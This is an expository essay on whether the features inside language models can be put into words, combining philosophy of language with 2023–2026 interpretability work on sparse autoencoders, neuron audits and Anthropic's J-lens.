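Every latent starts out unlabelled, and often it stays that way only because nobody has paid to have it labelled. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported, about $200 per million latents, machine-written descriptions of all 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,800.

"Never named" can also mean that nobody has noticed the property. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people have started dying younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else for the cause, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The common factor might be a known disease, or one that nobody had detected and so had no name.

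Cappelen and Dever, both philosophers of language, consider the undetected disease a fairly harmless case. It has no name only because no one has discovered it. As soon as doctors found it, they could add one noun for it and describe it in terms they already use, such as its symptoms and how it spreads.

### No single word

The Dutch word "gezelligheid" means a warmth and cosiness people feel in company, sometimes along with friendship. The Korean "jeong" is an affection that develops only over time and can include some hate. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses both as examples of thoughts that are awkward to express in a language without the word. English has no exact equivalent of either word, but a sentence can give a fair idea of each.

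Both are also things that a human language has named. To show that no language has a word for something, one would have to check several thousand languages and the jargon of every trade. A lawyer might call the lease clause a "proviso", but probably wouldn't use that word for the recipe step. Whether something counts as one word also depends partly on spelling. German speakers can join their words for "rule" and "exception" into "Regelausnahme", while English speakers would leave a space.

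A rough count shows how common it is for something to have no word of its own. Someone who knows 20,000 words can form 20,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴³, strings of ten words. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ makes sense, that leaves about 10²³ meaningful strings, or 5 × 10¹⁸ for every word the person knows. There are 400 million two-word strings, nearly twelve times the number of latents in that SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

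Almost everything people can describe therefore has no word of its own. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the exact placement of chairs around a table, which would come up too rarely for a word to be useful. So we should expect most of a model's features to lack a word, even if they are all easy to explain.

Despite their title, Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, but they object that the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin words for a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that any of those concepts is impossible to describe in existing words.

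### No description of usable length

The number of ways to sort things grows even faster than the number of phrases. There are 2¹⁴³ ways to divide 143 texts into members and non-members of a group, slightly more than the number of ten-word strings that a 20,000-word vocabulary allows. Some of these groupings must therefore have no ten-word description of their own. Each word carries at most 14.3 bits, so picking out a typical grouping of a million texts would take about 70,000 words.

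Typical groupings are random, though, and wouldn't continue in new texts. The claim is interesting only if some real structure also lacks a usable description. To make it testable, we need to fix three things: the maximum length L of a description D, the person who will read it, and how accurate that person has to be. Let g(x) be 1 if text x belongs to the cluster and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(D, x) be the reader's guess after reading D. The description is usable if it has at most L words and

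P[ r(D, x) = g(x) ] ≥ a

on new texts, half of them from the cluster. The even split matters because, if only one text in 1,000 belonged, a reader who always answered "no" would be right 99.9% of the time. The claim is then that no such D exists.

The claim is probably true of many neurons if a description is limited to one word, because they can take a long phrase to describe, but it would be true of far fewer if the limit were one textbook. It also depends on the reader, since a description full of legal terms might be clear to a solicitor but not to a cook.

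One good description is enough to refute the claim, but nobody can try all 10⁴³ short ones. If GPT-4 writes a bad description of a neuron, that shows only that one attempt failed. The claim would become more plausible if a thousand attempts by different models and people all failed, at least for descriptions of the length they tried.

Some people mean something even stronger, a structure that no description of any length could capture. Philosophers have argued about whether such structure is possible since long before language models existed, usually using colours or foreign languages as examples.

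### Shades of colour

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can tell apart more shades of colour than they have general concepts for. English speakers express such concepts with words like "lime" and "chartreuse". If he was right, everyone sees distinctions that they have no words for.

John McDowell disagreed in *Mind and World* (1994). As *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes him, someone looking at a shade can express a concept "exactly as fine-grained as the experience" just by saying "that shade". But McDowell added that the person must be able to recognise the shade after the sample has gone, if only for a short time. Otherwise the phrase would be like the claim of Wittgenstein's man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

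Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, accepts McDowell's condition but thinks people can see differences without meeting it. He imagines someone who looks at two similar green samples side by side and consistently says they differ. An examiner then shows the person one of the samples ten times, each time asking whether it is the one that was on the left. The person says yes five times and no five times. They can see the difference, but by McDowell's condition they have no concept of either shade.

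Kelly thinks this is common. People choosing paint often prefer one of two colour chips, drop both, and can't remember which one they liked. A defender of McDowell could reply that the person has only one concept, "that difference", and Kelly admits he isn't sure how to answer this. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, reaches a conclusion similar to McDowell's without relying on phrases like "that shade". He argues that nobody can perceive a shade without a concept of it.

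Whoever is right, shades of colour can be described. An ordinary computer screen has about 16.7 million colour settings, each with a six-character code. Chartreuse is 7FFF00, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between it and 7FFE00. The code specifies the setting exactly, but most readers need a screen to see what it looks like.

Latents have codes too, such as "number 48,213 in this SAE" or the 4,096 numbers that give the latent's direction. McDowell's example of a rose shows what these codes lack. Someone who remembers the colour of a rose can want their walls painted "that shade". If they forget the colour, they can still want "the shade of the rose I saw on Tuesday", but without any particular colour in mind. In the same way, an index number picks out one latent, but a reader can't learn from it which texts activate that latent.

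Showing someone the three texts from the lease cluster and saying "that sort of thing" isn't enough to name the cluster, because the texts might be alike in making exceptions or in being 32 tokens long. Pointing at examples works fairly well for colours because people with normal vision tend to extend a sample to new cases in the same way. We can't assume that people will extend a model's clusters the way the model does.

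McDowell's condition suggests a fair test. A person studies many texts from the cluster and many from outside it, then sorts 20 new texts, half of which belong, without looking back at the examples. Someone who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. A person who does that well on texts from new sources has probably learned to recognise the cluster, and any name they give it will mean something, even if they can't define it. Pointing to examples therefore counts as naming the cluster only if someone can pass this test.

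The argument about colours does show that a mind can draw finer distinctions than it has words for, and it is easy to build a model that does the same. In the toy latent space, the cat probe scored the kitten text at 0.86 and the tomcat text at 0.67, and English has no separate words for those two degrees of being about cats. This kind of mismatch must be extremely common in models trained on human text. It is also mild, because a familiar word and a number describe each degree well.

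### Languages that nobody could translate

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, considered whether others might organise the world with concepts that we could never translate into ours. He treated a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Translation would fail completely if no significant range of sentences in a language could be translated, and partially if one range could be translated and another couldn't.

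He argued that complete failure makes no sense, roughly as follows:

1. To recognise an activity as speech, we have to credit the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
2. We can hardly credit anyone with beliefs that complex unless we can translate what they say.
3. Any evidence that we could translate none of it would therefore also be evidence that it wasn't speech.

Davidson acknowledged that the link between translating people's words and describing their beliefs needed more explanation. He also considered the objection that we might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but the small differences could add up so that nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have reason to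 wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people whose mental age stays at nine for life can't grasp some truths that other adults can, and that beings as far above us as we are above them might grasp truths that we never could. He found it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what humans can conceive.

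Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks that Nagel showed only why his own view is intuitive. Philosophers who reject that view believe they have strong reasons, and Nagel had to show what was wrong with those reasons. Edward offers a different example, in which a child who can play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests suggest that the child never will.

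The explanation uses only concepts that the child has, such as "king" and "move", but it may be too long for the child to follow. If the losing player had 30 legal replies at each of three turns, a complete explanation would cover 27,000 sequences of moves, although a forced checkmate usually involves far fewer. Edward concludes that a truth can be expressible in our concepts but beyond our understanding. He uses this to defend Davidson, who claimed that no language can express a truth that ours can't. That claim doesn't require us to be able to understand every truth.

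The chess example fits neural networks better than the Plutonians do. A latent might contain no exotic concept and still lack a usable description, because describing it in everyday words would take more conditions and exceptions than anyone could keep track of.

Davidson's argument that we could never recognise an untranslatable language doesn't carry over very well to latent spaces. It concerns what we need in order to recognise speech, and nobody has to treat an activation as speech. Researchers can recognise a pattern they can't describe by showing that a cluster recurs in new texts, or that a direction changes a model's output.

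Cappelen and Dever also deny that translation must always succeed. We might see that an alien was sorting objects intelligently, yet find that none of our categories matched its groupings. Davidson-style translation also relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and AI systems may have no desires and only something loosely like beliefs.

Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more useful here. He thought we could make sense of differences between conceptual schemes "by reference to the common part", as creativesoul, a member of an online philosophy forum, quotes him. He also warned that belief and meaning depend on each other, so an odd statement could come from an unusual belief or an unusual use of a word.

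If a latent is active on texts about cod, herring and whales, the model might wrongly treat whales as fish, or the latent might track sea animals in general. If it is also active on texts about crabs but not on texts about trout, "sea animals" is the better description. We can work this out only because we already understand most of the surrounding texts. Models trained on human text share a great deal with us, so Davidson's argument gives some reason to expect that we can describe their unfamiliar categories by comparing them with familiar ones.

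### Compressibility

There is also a mathematical argument against structure that is beyond all description, though none of the philosophers above makes it. It combines Dennett's criterion for real patterns with a theorem that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov discovered independently in the 1960s.

By Dennett's criterion, a real pattern makes possible a description shorter than a list of all the data. The theorem concerns universal languages, in which one can write any possible computer program. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest description of data x in a universal language U, and K_V(x) is the same for another universal language V, then

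K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. You can turn any description in U into one in V by putting an interpreter for U, written in V, in front of it. The interpreter is the same for every description, so it always adds the same length.

English with mathematical notation counts as a universal language because people can use it to specify any program exactly. So if a pattern has a short description in another universal language, it has a description in English and mathematics that is longer by at most the constant c. Any real pattern with a description that a computer could use would therefore also have one that people could write.

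The same conclusion follows more directly for a latent space. A neural network is a finite program, so we can describe any cluster in it exactly by giving all the network's weights, the cluster's direction and a threshold. This description specifies which texts fall in the cluster but doesn't explain why those texts matter.

It is also useless to a human reader. At 14.3 bits per word, the 112 billion bits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights come to nearly 8 billion words, which would take about 60 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A shorter description may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one, and no algorithm can find the shortest description of every possible pattern.

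A pattern that meets Dennett's criterion may not have a short description either. Suppose a direction divides a million texts into two halves. Listing which text goes where takes about a million bits. A pattern that shortens that list by 1% is real by his criterion, but the description still takes 990,000 bits, or about 69,000 words, the length of a novel.

Short descriptions can also be hard to use. For example, "texts whose letters, numbered from 1 to 26, add up to a prime number" is brief and precise, but nobody could sort texts by it at a glance. Someone with a computer could do it immediately, so how usable a description is depends on the reader's tools and time as well as its length.

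The argument rules out structure in a network that no description of any length could capture, but some real structure may still have no usable description. The argument also suggests that whether a structure has a usable description can change as people's vocabulary grows. Suppose each of ten new terms has a definition that uses the previous term twice. Every definition is short, but writing out the last term in full takes 1,024 uses of the original one. People who learned the ten definitions in order could use a description that nobody else could.

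Number words show how much such additions can help. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out that few people, if any, could invent number words, but nearly everyone learns them easily along with the rest of the language. People without number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even if they live among others who count. Lupyan and colleagues describe vocabularies as compression schemes that many generations of speakers have built up for the world as humans experience it.

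They also argue that a powerful enough system learns this compressed picture of the world when it trains on text. If they are right, many of the patterns in a language model should have fairly short descriptions in human languages, because people wrote the data in those languages. For these patterns, the extra length should be much smaller than the constant c, which is the worst case. But Lupyan and colleagues don't measure what share of a model's activations this applies to. Texts also contain regularities that their writers never thought about, and a model may learn those just as well.

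### Alien content

In the argument from compressibility, a pattern is something to reproduce. Cappelen and Dever are interested in content, their term for what a system's states or outputs mean. They argue that if a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", the words alone don't establish that the output means that Lucie is high risk. The same English words could mean something else when the system produces them.

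In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever noted that AI outputs seem to mean the same as the corresponding human sentences, and asked how that could be. They argued that existing theories of meaning are too focused on humans. For example, a theory that bases meaning on speakers' intentions won't work for a system that has none. They favoured more general versions of externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use.

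The 2024 paper explores the possibility that some AI content really is alien. The factor behind the falling lifespans might cut across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories, so that none of our words or phrases matched it. We would still know that the system was sorting things into a category, and we might learn that category from examples or find a close one of our own. The paper also describes a hypothetical system that draws maps with increasingly strange geometry, mixing space, time and politics, until nobody could recognise its output as maps.

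In the draft paper *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund argues that these cases differ in kind. A category that matches none of ours is like Goodman's "grue". It may be too strange for us to learn, but the word for it is still an ordinary predicate, a word that applies to some things and not others. A language would be structurally alien if it had no names or predicates, or nothing that could be true or false. Eklund believes such languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

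He also warns that a language can look more alien than it is. Suppose its speakers say "Socrates Plato", with no verb, to mean that Socrates is the same person as Plato. The sentence looks bizarre, but it can be explained in one line. Similarly, some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which anyone who has seen a clock face can understand.

These distinctions affect what researchers can find. Each latent in an SAE works like a predicate that applies to a greater or lesser degree, so training an SAE can turn up a latent for a grue-like category. But if a model represented something in a format more like a map, the SAE would still break it into separate latents. Researchers might then mistake the results of an unsuitable method for many strange categories.

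A strange pattern may also have no content. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When his friend points out that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings in a different way, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Anyone who claims that a system has alien content has to explain, as Alex does not, why the feature in question could give rise to meaning. If the lease cluster recurs, that shows a regularity, but showing that it has content would require saying what the model uses it for or what it tracks.

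If an AI system has content that we can't translate, Cappelen and Dever think we could still communicate with it, if imperfectly. We could use an expression of our own that does a similar job. "I am in pain" doesn't mean quite the same as "ouch", because it reports the pain instead of expressing it, but it is close enough for most purposes. We could also describe part of the content, as people do when they describe a painting.

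We could also adopt the system's concept as our own. They invent the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes a system's red light flash. If the word simply means "has the feature that makes the light flash", it only gives us a way to refer to the feature, as a latent's number does. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as it would if we had always had a word for it. But they aren't sure this is possible, because people who defer to experts about a word's meaning may be relying on knowledge that an AI system doesn't have.

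None of this shows that current language models have alien content. Eklund points out that a system with only general learning abilities could still learn a human language with exactly the structure it has for humans. He sees less reason to expect familiar structure in a language that such a system developed by itself. A model's activations fall between these two cases, because training shapes them to predict human sentences, but nothing requires each step of the calculation to match a human concept.

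Partial mismatch is therefore the more likely case. Hewitt and colleagues expect even concepts that people and models seem to share to differ on close inspection. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider "sentiment" a bad label for it, but think the neuron probably departs from human ideas of sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out.

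Researchers can measure the size of such a mismatch. Suppose a latent is active on 100 texts in a sample, and the label "sarcasm" fits 80 of those and 20 others. Of the 120 texts that activate the latent or fit the label, 80 do both, which is two thirds. A longer description, such as "sarcasm, except in quotations", might raise that share to three quarters, and a paragraph might raise it further. Any of the latent's activity that the best description of a given length fails to predict remains unnamed at that length.

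## How much of a model can be put into words

In October 2026, published estimates of how much of a language model people understand ranged from less than 0.01% to about 90%, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some count the neurons with a recognisable function, while others measure how much of an activation can be reconstructed from a description, or how much of its own activity a model can describe. None of these measures unnamed structure directly, because what a method misses could also be noise or the result of a flaw in the method.

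### Low scores in 2023

The recent estimates mostly concern neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each language model layer that works on one token's vector at a time. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. An MLP neuron computes a single number from the token's vector, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's vector. Researchers can therefore label a neuron by what makes it active or by what it adds.

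OpenAI's 2023 project labelled GPT-2's neurons by what made them active, but only about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year, Bricken and colleagues got an equally poor result from a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October 2026 essay against the superposition account of mixed neurons. He helped find some of the evidence that he now thinks the field misread, and he calls his view a working hypothesis.

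### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might show, and seeing V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

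The pool table is better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, because nobody who had only the label "cats and cars" would have predicted it. But people can often find something that a set of pictures has in common if they look for it. A fairer test would use plain V shapes on a blank background and cats photographed from angles that hide the V. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

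Other descriptions of the same network are possible. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and split some mixed neurons into cleaner features. This one neuron could still track a V shape while "cat" and "car" are readable from combinations of neurons. Dennett would probably have accepted both patterns as real.

Cammarata also found more than a hundred "pose" neurons in Inception v1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before, although researchers had studied this network very closely. People who label pictures by the objects in them can easily miss a pose, and when Cammarata gets stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without listing groups of nouns. The pose neurons were unnamed only in the weakest sense, because a short phrase about which way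 an object faces would describe one.

Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the final layer of Inception v1. He has since retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers developed to help deep layers learn. He now considers 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If he is right, much of what nobody could describe in the original layer was an artefact of its architecture. He also found, in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, that small networks use one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones have neurons for specific cars.

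Cammarata also disputes the circuit that first introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from them. He now reports that nothing does, and he knows of no other published circuit with the expected structure.

### Neurons that branch

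Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron, during training, comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would have combined unrelated things because they rarely occur together, so knowing half of what a neuron detects would barely help predict the other half.

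The chain resembles Goodman's coloured cards. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, but the three have no single property in common. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated meanings, although someone who had watched it develop could explain it in a sentence. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two therefore depends on whether a shared history counts as a shared meaning.

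In other cases the connection is hard to see. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. A labeller who couldn't decode Base64 would have reported an arbitrary mixture.

He also describes a neuron that tracks the feeling of having been right when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. English has no single word for that feeling, but a short description is enough for most readers to recognise it. Neurons for feelings or social cues like this are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. thezvi compares them to compound words in German.

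### Counting main jobs

The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would not yet be understood.

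The share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures depends on how much weak activity one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's labelling tool also listed unrelated functions for it, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it only examined earlier words. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates the share at closer to 97%, based on small samples.

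Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

A null model would show how much this matters. Suppose researchers made up fake neurons by combining half the examples from one real neuron with half from another, and asked the same judges to find their main job. If p is the true share of single-job poles, q is the share of mixtures that judges mistake for one job, and judges always recognise a real single job, then

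observed share = p + q(1 − p)

An observed share of 90% means a true share of about 88% if q is 20%, but only 50% if q is 80%. A judge inventive enough to connect almost anything would produce a high q.

The criteria also make it hard to compare 2023 with 2026.

| Audit | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Explanation passes the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
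| Cammarata, as reported by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job per pole, small offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The first two rows both concern GPT-2 XL, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from better tools and a different criterion, not from models becoming easier to understand. Nobody knows how much each contributed. Only the rise from 70% to 90% could reflect newer and larger models, though Qwen3-32B's score counts poles, while GPT-2 XL's counts neurons.

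### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLPs in such a model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the few occasions when it is strongly active, which is also when descriptions fit best. They then grouped each neuron's activity by what it does in circuits, treating similarity between the texts as secondary. Most neurons had a single role or one that greatly outweighed the others, although they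 concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They tested the written descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron caused, measured against the most that could be recovered.
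- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages. In a million passages, the judge would find 950 of the 1,000 active ones but also pick about 50,000 inactive ones, so only about 2% of its picks would be right. The writing test is more convincing, because a description that only fitted the collected excerpts would probably not lead to text that activates the neuron more strongly than any of them.

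Simulation comes closest to measuring what a description leaves out. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be recovered, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.0058. The remaining 0.0022 of the recoverable loss is an effect of the neuron that the description doesn't capture. It could include unnamed structure, but it could also come from the judge's mistakes, or from small differences in strength that the description is too short to include.

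### From single neurons to a whole model

Researchers could understand most of a model's neurons without understanding most of the model. Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and labelling each neuron doesn't explain what any pair does together.

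Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. His estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as someone could know nearly every word in a language without having read 0.01% of its books. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.

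The number of MLP neurons a model needs for each token also grows with the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. It was the first post from a new LessWrong account, and nobody appears to have checked the results independently.

| Model family | Sizes tested | Neurons needed per token |
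|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons required fell with model size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number required rose. inneratom-ai takes this rise as evidence against calling large models clean. But Cammarata expects bigger models to have narrower neurons, and such models will probably use more neurons at once.

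The rising number is a problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation, however. At ten words per neuron, describing what the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would take 2.9 million words, or eight days of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute. That description would be far too long to use, even if every part of it were clear.

The post also reports that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens into groups. Much of the apparent order in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

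### What sparse autoencoders miss

Neuron audits cover only the MLPs. SAEs can be applied to a whole activation, including what attention contributed, but they don't explain all of it. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left as much as 35% of the variance unexplained.

The toy latent space shows how a residue can contain structure. Suppose an SAE has only the cat and bridge directions. Its best reconstruction of the lease clause, which lies at (0.10, 0.20, 0.90), uses the cat direction at a strength of 0.49 and the bridge direction at 0.23. That gives (0.41, 0.21, 0.18) and leaves a residue of about (−0.31, 0, 0.72). The recipe and the chess aside leave almost the same residue, whereas noise would have left a different one each time.

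Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested whether real residues are predictable in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a linear formula that predicts the residue e from the activation x:

e ≈ M·x + c

M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. About half of the residue and more than 90% of its length could be predicted this way. The texts that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did. So a good part of the residue isn't random.

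The residue may be linearly predictable because the SAE has not yet learned some features. These would add to x along fixed directions, and a linear formula could predict what they add, as in the lease example. The residue can also be linearly predictable because the SAE underestimates the strength of its latents, as some older SAEs systematically did. If an SAE made every reconstruction 10% too short but otherwise perfect, the residue would be exactly 0.1·x, and a linear formula would predict it completely even though no feature was missing.

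Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the part of the error the formula couldn't predict, and suggested that the SAE itself introduces some of it. This part wasn't harmless noise, because it contributed to the rise in loss when they replaced the activation with its reconstruction. For now, the unpredictable part could be any mixture of faults in the method and structure that doesn't lie along straight lines.

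Some features may be too rare to find. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens, a training run on 8 billion activations contains about eight examples of it, and a latent that helps with only eight activations would barely improve an SAE. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, as suggesting that "a large fraction of the neural network universe is effectively unobservable dark matter". People also have little reason to coin words for very rare things, so unnamed structure could be common among these rare features, though nobody can estimate how common from what an SAE leaves unexplained alone.

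### Latents that are active much of the time

Training pushes an SAE to use few latents on each token, but some latents are active on a large share of tokens. These dense latents are hard to label from examples, because half the excerpts in a collection may activate them. Researchers suspected that dense latents were artefacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether training itself produces dense latents. They removed from the activations the subspace that the dense latents covered, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training were the cause, the new SAE should have had just as many dense latents. It had far fewer, so the cause lay mostly in the activations.

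Many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that rises above and falls below an average. Some dense latents tracked a token's position in the text or its part of speech. Others affected how strongly the model favoured words beginning with a particular letter, or the entropy of its predictions (how spread out they were). All of these properties already had names, but someone looking for a common topic in the excerpts would not have thought of them.

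Sun and colleagues also found latents that reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most. That description is mathematical and leaves out which property of the text varies along that direction, so some of these latents may be better candidates for unnamed structure.

### Curves

The linear formula for SAEs also works poorly for features that lie on curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The model's activations for different counts lay along a curve that took up about six dimensions, and each relevant SAE latent covered only a stretch of it.

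A circle shows why this happens. Suppose a property runs evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the time on a clock, and an SAE uses one of N evenly spaced directions at a time. The share of the squared length that it fails to rebuild is on average

½ − sin(2a)/(4a), with a = π/N

The SAE misses 18% with four latents, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. Four latents, one each for right, up, left and down, could rebuild every point exactly if the SAE used two at once. But a point halfway between right and up would then need two strengths of 0.71, totalling 1.41, and the penalty on strengths favours one latent with a strength of about 1.

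An SAE therefore tends to cut a curve into pieces. Each piece might get an accurate label, such as "about 40 characters into the line", but the list of latents has no entry for the whole curve. This gap is a fault of the method, and English can describe the whole curve as "characters since the last line break". Someone who counted latents might report 24 narrow and rather odd concepts where the model has one.

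### Words a model is about to use

Researchers have also looked for the parts of an activation that the model itself can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures the average causal effect of an activation on the model's later outputs across many contexts, as Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In outline, the lens scores a word t like this:

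score(t) = w_t · J̄ · h

Here h is the activation, J̄ is the table of slopes averaged over contexts, and w_t is the vector the model's last step uses for t.

The lens averages a direction's effect across contexts, so opposite effects cancel. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "France" by 0.8 in one context and 0.6 in another. The average is 0.7, and the lens detects the direction. If a push along a second direction raises the score by 0.9 in one context and lowers it by 0.9 in the other, the average is zero and the lens misses it, even though the effect is larger in each context.

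The directions the lens finds make up what the paper calls the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes it as a reportable part of the activations in a band of intermediate layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small set of contents becomes available for report and reasoning while most processing stays automatic.

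The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" appears in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities, such as reasoning through several steps without writing them down.

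Much of the other 90% supports grammar and fluency, and linguists have names for many of the patterns involved. A textbook can describe grammatical rules that people follow but can't state. The J-lens measures whether an activation pushes the model towards saying a word, not whether a person could describe that activation.

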